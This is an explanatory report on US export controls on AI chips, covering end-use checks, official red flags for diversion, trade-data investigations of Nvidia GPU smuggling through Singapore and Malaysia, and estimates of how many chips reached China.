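# End-use checks and AI chip smuggling cases: how often suspected diversion turns out to be innocent

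## Export controls on AI chips and the four ways a suspicion can end

US export controls on AI chips require a government license to ship the most capable AI processors to China and some other countries. These are mostly Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the controls. Chinese companies want more of these chips than licenses have allowed, and some buyers try to get them through firms in third countries. When an odd purchase makes officials suspicious, they may find a smuggling ring or an ordinary business with an unusual address, but quite often the suspicion is never resolved. Estimating how often each of these happens requires knowing what the rules forbid, where officials can lose track of a chip, and what counts as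 resolving a suspicion.

### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the rules on October 7, 2022. It required a license to send chips above a set performance level to China, and Nvidia responded with slower models that stayed under the limit. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limit and covered more countries. It also required a license to sell to a buyer anywhere in the world if that buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

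Since then the US has both tightened and loosened the rules. The law firm King & Spalding lists further rounds of changes in October and December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers for licensing. BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply in full, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*. A month earlier the Trump administration had restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China without a license.

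The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule and adds a license requirement for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but excludes buyers headquartered in the US. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes the rule's statement that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

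For nearly all of the period covered by the 2024 to 2026 cases, a seller needed no US license to ship AI chips to a Singaporean or Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. US officials had no application to review, so any doubts about the buyer usually came after the sale.

Export controls still only partly cover companies owned by restricted parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a public Entity List of foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply, and it usually refuses those licenses. In September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. For AI chips, the headquarters test still covers many of these subsidiaries, provided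 somebody can identify the parent company.

### What China may buy now

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, so an applicant could expect a refusal. BIS then published a rule that introduced case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register 2026). To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a regulatory measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.

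The conditions are heavy. The applicant must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. The Chinese customer must screen remote users of the chips. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each batch before the batch leaves the country. Chips above the limits, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, stay under the presumption of denial. H200s sent to China from a third country do too, because the easing covers only exports from the United States.

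Deliveries of AI chips to China have lagged behind approvals. According to a House committee count reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that the BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

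Sales then picked up, and stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. Beijing has also been restricting imports, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of that stock as sold, or one of the numbers is wrong. As of early December 2026, a seller can still apply for a license to send H200s to China, but Nvidia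 is not sending any.

Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data center was close to proof of a breach. Investigators now have to rule out a license first, which means finding out which individual chip it is and how it got there. The Wire China notes that the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, a case about Nvidia chips smuggled to China, on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump announced the H200 sales.

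### The route of a server, and where the seller loses sight of it

Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes it. A server maker, such as the US company Super Micro, builds the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine. It sells the servers to a distributor or directly to a buyer, often a company that rents out computing power. The buyer puts them in a data center, which may belong to someone else and may be in a different country from the buyer's registered office.

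Each seller in this chain deals mainly with the next buyer. Nvidia may know only what the server maker tells it about the final customer. The server maker knows the delivery address and what the buyer has written about how the goods will be used. Once a warehouse or freight company has signed for the crates, the sales paperwork doesn't show whether the servers were installed in racks or loaded onto another truck. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track the chips themselves, but their bills have not become law.

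Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The country's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, describes servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police want to know whether the servers then left Malaysia for another destination, contrary to the declarations. The companies' declarations were not enough to settle this, so the police needed records from the places the servers had come from and gone to, and they depended on other governments for those records.

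*Transshipment* is sending goods through an intermediary country on the way to their destination. It is often lawful, and ports like Singapore depend on it. *Diversion* is moving a controlled item to a user, place or purpose other than the one declared or permitted. Whether transshipped goods have been diverted depends on what the papers declare and what happens after the last port. A *shell buyer* is a company with little or no real business that buys goods for a concealed customer. In a March 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three defendants conspired to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through such companies in Southeast Asia.

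Officials look beyond the delivery address mainly through the *end-use check*, a visit to a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and uses the goods as declared. They can visit before shipment (a pre-license check) or after it (a post-shipment verification). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries across all types of controlled goods, only 54 of them before shipment. A sale that needs no license rarely prompts a pre-license check, so most AI chips bound for Southeast Asia in these years could realistically be checked only after shipment, if at all.

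### Renting a chip is different from moving it

A Chinese company can get computing power without possessing any chips by renting time on machines in Malaysia and using them over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. On this reading, a data center company with no Chinese parent could buy AI chips, keep them where it had said it would, and rent all of their computing time to a customer in Beijing without breaking the controls.

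The November 2026 rule narrows that freedom. A seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 570 chips at 21,000 TPP each, the ceiling for case-by-case review, or more chips of a weaker model. Linked data centers count together. The requirement also applies if the use changes later, so a server that stays in place can come to need a license because its owner signs a new customer. Data centers already serving such customers at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated aim is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American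 Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

The extent of the old freedom is open to some dispute. The new rule makes statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements contestable.

The two suspicions call for different evidence. An inspector can check whether chips have gone to China by counting the servers in a data hall and comparing serial numbers. Those checks can't show whether a Chinese company is using the chips remotely, which requires contracts, payment records and network logs. A buyer that hasn't physically diverted any chips can therefore still do what US officials hoped to prevent, and before November 2026 it could often do so legally.

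### Whose law applies

The US claims that its export controls apply to a chip wherever it goes, but police in the countries it passes through enforce their own laws. Singapore's ministry says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore instead prosecutes dishonesty under its own law. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation over the purchase of servers. Taiwan also prosecutes under its own laws, and its Foreign Trade Act sets up a separate permit system for strategic high-tech goods.

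A verdict abroad may therefore settle a narrower question than the one US officials first asked. A fraud conviction in Singapore would establish that somebody lied to buy servers, but neither a conviction nor an acquittal would by itself show whether the servers reached China or stayed in Malaysia.

### Four ways a suspicion can end

A suspicion ends as *diversion confirmed* when there is a guilty plea or conviction based on the movement of the goods, or when the chips are found somewhere they were not authorized to be. An indictment is not enough, however detailed.

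Other suspicions end with an *innocent explanation confirmed*. Officials find the declared user running the servers in the declared data center, or they find records showing that what looked suspicious was, for example, a lawful resale or a parent company paying the bills from another country.

Sometimes the *check is not possible* because the host government refuses the visit, the buyer has left its address, or the officials get in but cannot find anyone able to account for the goods. Sometimes the *case stays open* because the inquiry is still running or the authorities let it drop without publishing a finding. BIS rates checks as favorable, unfavorable or unverified, but those ratings describe the result of one visit, and a case can go on for years afterward.

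A flag is a false lead only if somebody looked into it and found an innocent explanation. In the last two outcomes, nobody has found any explanation. Insufficient evidence to charge a person does not make a flag a false lead either. In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence to charge one individual in the Megaspeed inquiry, but they kept investigating the company.

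The share of flagged shipments reported as innocent depends on how a report counts the last two outcomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials flag 100 shipments. They confirm diversion in 10, find an innocent explanation for 40, cannot check 20, and leave 30 open. Counting the 50 unresolved cases as innocent gives an innocent rate of 90 percent, while counting them as smuggling gives a diversion rate of 60 percent, six times what officials have confirmed. Excluding them gives an innocent rate of 80 percent, but this assumes that the unresolved cases resemble the resolved ones. That is doubtful, because a shell buyer with an empty office is harder to inspect than a real company with staff. The figures support only a range of 40 to 90 innocent shipments out of 100.

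The two unresolved outcomes also differ from each other. A check that could not be completed can add to suspicion if the buyer has vanished, but we learn little about any one company if the government turns away all foreign inspectors. An open case may mean only that not enough time has passed, and the outcomes for the same set of flags will look different when someone counts them again two years later.

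Official statistics can lead to the same mistake. In fiscal year 2025, BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures. The difference of 473 can't be taken as the number of harmless shipments, because the annual report doesn't show that the two counts cover the same shipments. Officials may also have released a detained shipment or returned it to the exporter, or they may still be holding it.

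## What makes a transaction or a buyer look suspicious

Suspicion about an AI chip shipment usually starts with paperwork. A sales manager at a server maker, or a BIS specialist reading shipping records months later, notices that a buyer is very new or that its address belongs to a freight company. Official guidance calls such a feature a *red flag*, meaning a reason to inquire further. Less often, suspicion starts when an insider tells the authorities what happened to the goods.

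### The 2025 red flags for AI chips

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The guidance lists eleven red flags specific to AI chips, in addition to a general list for all controlled goods, and recommends checks on new customers. A seller may not go ahead with a sale if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to, and it may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out. In practice, a seller that notices a red flag needs an explanation before it ships. BIS doesn't describe the scheme behind each flag or the possible innocent explanations, but most of them are easy to work out.

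BIS asks sellers to look more closely at a customer that received no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or that has bought many more since, and to check when the customer was incorporated. Somebody may have set the company up to buy for Chinese customers whom the controls had cut off. But the rush for AI chips that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 produced a whole industry of companies that rent out computing power. Nearly all of them either did not exist before October 2022 or have bought far more chips since, so these flags alone hardly separate shell buyers from the honest majority.

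Another flag is an unknown delivery or installation address, or a customer that won't say where its headquarters or ultimate parent is. Smugglers have reason to withhold these details, but a distributor that buys servers for stock may also leave the installation address blank because it hasn't found a customer yet. BIS recognizes this as normal business. The answers it suggests sellers offer on their customer forms include holding goods for stock, reselling them and renting out computing power. If a new cloud company buys through such a distributor, the server maker may see only the distributor's name and warehouse. Refusing to name a parent company is harder to excuse, although some private investors prefer secrecy.

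The red flag that depends most on physical facts is a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers. A recent eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts or more, so a hundred of them need at least a megawatt, far more than an ordinary office has. If the declared site can't run the servers, they may be going somewhere else. The innocent explanation is usually timing. A grid connection can take years, and a buyer that has waited months for scarce chips may accept delivery before the building is ready. A buyer that rents space in someone else's data center also has to get confirmation from its landlord.

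The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends that sellers get a written statement from the data center and, ideally, visit it or send an independent auditor. It also wants extra scrutiny of sites that can supply 10 megawatts or more to AI servers, because they could train AI models for Chinese customers without any chip leaving the building. A site too small to run the servers can also attract suspicion.

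A company that rents out computing power for remote use raises a red flag if it can't confirm that none of its users has headquarters in China. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026, so an honest company with Chinese customers would raise this flag by answering truthfully. A license requirement began that month, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each user sees. A data center that runs recommendations for a Chinese retailer therefore can't give the confirmation but may still be within the law.

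The other flags concern the buyer's identity and address.

| What the seller sees | Possible diversion | Ordinary business that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A home address, no other site, and more chips than one person could use | An individual ordering for a concealed customer | A founder who registered a new company at home |
| A law office, virtual office or shipping company as the end user's address | A shell buyer with no premises | A holding company that exists to own or finance the servers |
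| Little presence online, or English and foreign-language websites that don't match | A company invented for the purchase | A firm with a few large customers and a neglected translation |
| An address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list | A listed company buying under a new name | Another tenant of a large office tower |
| A bank, freight forwarder or unrelated retailer as the final recipient | Goods sent on from a warehouse to an undeclared buyer | A lender that owns the servers until the buyer has paid, or a clerk's mistake on the form |
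| A purchaser in a country for which the chips need a license | A sale that bypasses licensing | A purchaser whose supplier already has the license |

Several flags often have the same cause. Suppose a company was founded in Malaysia in 2024 to rent out computing power, so it bought no chips before 2022. It has a one-page website, a registered address at its lawyer's office and a half-built data center, and it orders through a distributor that doesn't yet know where the servers will go. All five flags follow from the company being new, so together they are much weaker evidence of diversion than five independent flags would be.

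A shell buyer's file could look the same as a real startup's, or better. Anyone who has read the guidance can put up a decent website and sign an end-use statement for almost nothing, and a careful smuggler has more reason to do so than a busy founder. A working power supply and a list of paying customers cost much more to fake, but they are also harder for a seller to check from its own office.

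### How BIS chooses shipments to check

Export compliance specialists at BIS decide which foreign buyers its officers should visit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examines how they chose buyers in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when the concern was goods reaching Russia and Belarus. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists responsible. The audit did not cover AI chip checks, but the same BIS office runs those and records them in the same computer system.

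The formal process starts with an annual strategy that prioritizes certain goods and regions. Specialists look for matching transactions in shipping records, license files and intelligence reports, and a supervisor approves their choices. In practice, specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked candidates in spreadsheets, work that a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS had built its case system for investigations, and the system could not combine data from several sources. The search tools also couldn't filter shipments by red flag. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain systems, so experienced colleagues gave them spreadsheets to read.

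The specialists also searched in different ways. One looked at transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. BIS's main targeting guide, *End-Use Monitoring Targeting Priorities and Guidelines*, doesn't set a period. The auditors write that most specialists "did not indicate" whether they used the guide, but a few lines later they write that most did not know about it or use it. One specialist said they weren't familiar with it. Some specialists checked whether the parties had earlier violations, and others didn't mention doing so. None carried out a risk assessment for their region. They learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email.

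These problems were known by 2020, when the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reported that specialists used different methods. BIS agreed to write procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data into the case system and had too little detail to help anyone choose a shipment.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the new audit, which include defining a selection method, recording the reasons for each choice and building red flags into the search process. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push staff to rush. It also objected to the auditors' complaint that it checks less than 1 percent of exported items. That objection is reasonable, because most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm goods, pose little security risk. During the audited years, only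 11 export control officers and one analyst, posted in ten places, did most of the checks worldwide.

AI chips ought to be easier to target than the cheap electronics Russia needs for its weapons. Few companies build the servers, and a single order can be worth millions of dollars, so there are far fewer records to search. But the specialists had no license application to work from for most sales to Southeast Asia.

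### Why nobody can measure the flags' error rate

BIS would have to know which shipments had a given red flag, and what the checks on them showed, to learn how often that flag is a false lead. The specialists kept no records of the analysis behind their choices, so when a check ends favorably, nobody can reliably say which flag was wrong or whether the specialist had seen one at all. Other BIS offices also supplied company names for intelligence-related checks, with no standard procedure.

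Pooling the results doesn't solve this. Suppose one specialist picks buyers with earlier violations and finds problems in 30 percent of checks, while another picks by product type and finds them in 5 percent. If each orders 100 checks, the combined rate is 17.5 percent. If the first orders 50 the next year and the second orders 200, the combined rate falls to 10 percent. That drop could make the flags seem less reliable, even though neither the amount of smuggling nor the quality of either method has changed.

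Different look-back periods cause a similar distortion. A company that bought equipment five years ago is more likely to have moved, closed or legitimately resold it than one that bought last year. Officers will therefore fail to complete more checks on older transactions for reasons unrelated to diversion, and a specialist who favors those transactions will seem to find more suspicious companies.

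BIS defends its targeting by pointing out that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks ended with an unfavorable or unverified rating. That shows the checks turned up problems, but to judge how well its specialists choose shipments, BIS would also need results for shipments chosen at random. The specialists would be doing very well if 2 percent of random checks ended with those ratings, but little better than chance if 18 percent did.

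Random checks would also help estimate how much diversion raises no flag. BIS could choose one check in twenty at random, or 92 a year at the 2025 pace. Even if all 92 found the goods in place, and the inspectors had missed nothing, BIS could say with 95 percent confidence only that the diversion rate was below about 3 percent. If diversion is rare, BIS would need several years of such checks to get a useful estimate.

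### Screening by Nvidia and the server makers

Sellers see a buyer before BIS does. A seller following the guidance checks the names in an order against US restricted lists, looks up who owns the customer, and asks whether the goods fit the customer's business. It gets a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use, then looks for gaps and mismatches, such as a telephone number from the wrong country. The server maker or distributor that deals with the buyer is better placed to make these checks than Nvidia.

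In 2025 these steps were mostly advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from China. The new license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and the three other countries will also give officials a file on many buyers before shipment. Sellers to the exempt buyers with US headquarters must meet reporting requirements instead.

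Sellers weigh lost sales against the risk of a fine when deciding how strictly to screen buyers, and the balance has shifted toward strictness. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government has also slowed its training and outreach for exporters. A compliance officer who fears a large fine and can't easily get advice will probably turn away more doubtful orders, including some from honest companies.

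Nobody counts those refusals as false leads. The seller cancels the order and has little reason to find out whether the buyer was genuine, so an unknown number of innocent companies never enter official statistics. If sellers weed out the crudest shell buyers, the shipments BIS sees later will be going to honest companies and to smugglers with better paperwork, which makes the specialists' task harder.

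Screening also depends on the people inside the company. One of the three defendants in the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, had co-founded the company and was an executive vice president and board member. If the prosecutors' allegations are true, a senior insider was helping to get the servers to China, and customer questionnaires offer little protection against that.

### Tips from insiders

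An informant can know things that red flags don't show, such as which truck collected the crates or who really paid. Informants can also be mistaken or hold a grudge against an employer or competitor. Investigators still need to check a tip, but it often helps them decide where to look.

The US has no reward program specifically for tips about export violations, but the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create one, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, in May 2026. Its sponsor, Mike Rounds, says in his office's *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* that the bill would strengthen enforcement by rewarding people with credible information. An informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that BIS collects from original information, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).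 The bill was before the House in June 2026 and does not appear to have become law since.

The whistleblower reward for chip smuggling is modeled on the program of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. That program has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy research institute. A reward may work less well for chip smuggling, because the witnesses are often warehouse or data center staff in Asia, and a shell buyer with no assets pays no penalty for them to share. It would work best against a violator with money and a US presence, such as a server maker or a large distributor.

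In October 2026, the US Department of Justice began a separate program that pays an up-front award for a fraud tip that leads to criminal charges, so an informant doesn't have to wait for the government to collect a penalty (*Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud*, 2026). It is unclear whether a chip smuggling case built on false export papers would count as fraud under this program.

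## What customs and sales data can show

Journalists and research groups can't enter a warehouse or read a seller's customer forms, so they look for diverted chips mainly in trade records. Governments publish monthly totals for each product code and trading partner. For some countries, commercial data firms also sell records of individual shipments, which can list the exporter, the buyer, the goods and their declared value. Both the totals and the shipment records are based on what someone declared on a customs form.

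### How researchers trace a shipment

Researchers first have to identify the AI servers, and product codes help only a little. Shilov noted in an April 2025 article for the technology site Tom's Hardware that the codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. More detailed codes do put laptops in a separate category, but a $300,000 AI server still shares a category with the ordinary servers that run a company's email.

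Researchers search the goods descriptions for chip names such as A100 or H100, or for server models that usually contain them, and then check what the importer later exported. In 2024 C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, did this for The New York Times. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that had also exported similar hardware. The open-source investigators at All Eyes on Wagner (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. In two of them, a Vietnamese firm sent 8 and then 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong.

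The method can also find larger flows. According to a Bloomberg analysis of trade data described by GZERO Media, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024. India doesn't apply the US sanctions on Russia, so the exporter may have had little reason to disguise the goods.

Exporters who disguise their chips are much harder to find. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork listed them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second case, in which servers were listed as electric components. A search for "H100" would have missed both shipments.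 A search by price might have caught the first, because the units were worth about S$232,000 each, but a smuggler can lie about the value too.

When researchers can't follow the goods, they compare purchases with the data centers that could house them. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) makes this comparison for a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. Grunewald estimates that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers together have a few hundred. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, which would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers drawing at least 10 kilowatts each, or at least 100 megawatts in total. The company therefore probably didn't run them all in Thailand, though the comparison can't show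 where they went. The suspicion about Megaspeed is based on a similar gap between the chips it imported and those Nvidia first found on site.

### The C4ADS study

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records. In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The rest of the study examines who owns Megaspeed.

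C4ADS counted only restricted Nvidia chips that a shipment's record explicitly named and that were on their way to Hong Kong or mainland China, which US controls treat alike. This is much stronger evidence than a new company or an odd address. Anyone sending an H100 from Malaysia to Hong Kong in 2024 needed a US license, and BIS was reviewing applications under a presumption of denial.

Some shipments may still be misclassified or counted twice. An exporter might write "for A100" on a box that holds a cooling part or an empty server case. A shipment of A800s in mid-2023 could have been lawful, because Nvidia designed that chip to stay under the 2022 limit and BIS did not restrict it until that autumn. A consignment that stops in two countries can leave two export records. With only 50 shipments, correcting five such errors would cut the count by a tenth.

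The study probably misses far more shipments than it wrongly includes. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly too low, and the falsely described goods in the two Malaysian seizures were together worth more than all 50 shipments.

The university purchases are weaker evidence. A fact sheet on them, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives four examples of restricted hardware:

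- A state telecommunications institute signed a contract for four A100s.
- A maritime university wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards, but had not yet awarded the contract.
- Peking University's health science center bought an Nvidia network switch, which the controls cover, with Dell storage and a Huawei server.
- Minzu University bought a "facial recognition server", with no chip named.

Only the first is a signed contract for a named AI chip, the A100. Even those four chips may have reached China legally, because Nvidia could sell the A100 there until October 2022 and a reseller might still have had old stock. In an earlier study of Chinese military purchases, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identified 97 AI chips and concluded that probably none of them would have required a license under the rules at the time.

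### How a billing address became a destination

Singapore, a city of about six million people, came under suspicion in early 2025 partly because Nvidia's accounts showed a surprisingly large share of revenue from customers with billing addresses there. *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025) puts the share at about 18 percent. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) puts it at more than a fifth, probably for a different period. US officials were already looking into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore.

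Nvidia sorts its revenue by billing address, which can differ from where the chips go. Suppose a cloud company with its purchasing office in Singapore orders $100 million of chips for a data center in Japan. Nvidia ships the chips from Taiwan to Japan without passing through Singapore, but lists the $100 million under Singapore. A reader who takes the revenue figures for a list of destinations will think the chips arrived in Singapore. Because there aren't enough data centers there to use them all, the reader will conclude that somebody sent them on, and will probably guess China.

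The delivery figures show how big this mistake can be. A senior Singaporean official said in February 2025 that chips physically shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Lim gives 1 to 2 percent, citing the company and the government. So out of every $100 of revenue, Nvidia billed roughly $20 to Singapore and delivered a dollar or two's worth of chips there. The remaining $18 or $19 is simply revenue billed to Singapore for products delivered elsewhere.

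The delivery figure shows that Singapore wasn't the destination for a fifth of Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't clear any particular firm. One percent of Nvidia's revenue of about $130 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 is $1.3 billion. Singapore's first fraud charges, against three men, concerned transactions worth about $390 million, less than a third of that amount. A dishonest buyer could also pay from Singapore and have the goods delivered straight to Malaysia, and the delivery figure wouldn't include them.

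Nvidia's accounts would be a poor place to look for the fraud case, because it involves servers from Dell and Super Micro, and Nvidia normally bills the server maker, which then bills the buyer. Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said the investigation began with an anonymous tip, according to Gao and Hawkins.

### The rise in Malaysian imports

Malaysia's import figures are harder to dismiss because they count goods shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts the total for January to April 2025 at $6.45 billion, against $4.877 billion in all of 2024, based on Taiwanese government data posted on X. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* gives a similar figure for the first quarter, $3.6 billion, but describes it as nearly equal to all of 2024, which doesn't match TrendForce's total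 for that year. The two may have used different product codes. Both show imports rising, and Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 were 366 percent higher than a year earlier.

Malaysia had lawful uses for many chips. It had attracted over $25 billion of data center investment in 18 months, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. It also builds servers. A July 2025 TrendForce article describes a Super Micro plant in the state of Johor that can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles racks in Johor. A GPU that arrives at such a plant leaves the country again inside a server, so large exports would also be normal.

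Anyone building a Malaysian data center also had good reason to import chips early, because until the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies had to plan for it to apply from May 15.

Chinese demand can raise Malaysia's chip imports even if none of the chips go on to China. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers. Smuggling would also raise imports. *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that US officials believe organized smugglers operate through Malaysia. Wccftech cites a Malaysian minister who said there was no evidence of this.

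All of these would raise imports, so the import total can't distinguish between them. Records of what left Malaysia are more useful. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because an exporter has to hide the chips from Malaysian customs, while the importer has less reason to hide them in China, where selling them is legal.

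Such a gap can have innocent causes, though. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a factory in Johor sells a server to a Hong Kong distributor, which sells it on to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. These explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole $3.2 billion, but someone would have to match individual shipments in both countries' records to rule that out.

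Malaysia itself would have difficulty doing that. It has required permits for exporting or transshipping US-made AI chips since July 2025, but in December 2026 a minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who the chip customers were, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

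### How many chips smugglers move each year

The shipments researchers can trace are a tiny part of the estimated total. At $25,000 per chip, roughly the price in two of Epoch AI's cases, the 50 shipments in *Covert Compute* would come to about 540 chips. Estimates of all smuggling run to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI published its own estimate in April 2026 and compared it with the other two. The ranges below are 90 percent intervals. The earlier total for 2024 and 2025 combined is Epoch AI's sum of the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates.

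| Period | Earlier estimates, in chips | April 2026 estimate, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

Newer chips are more powerful, so Epoch AI also converts the total into the computing power of Nvidia's H100. It estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

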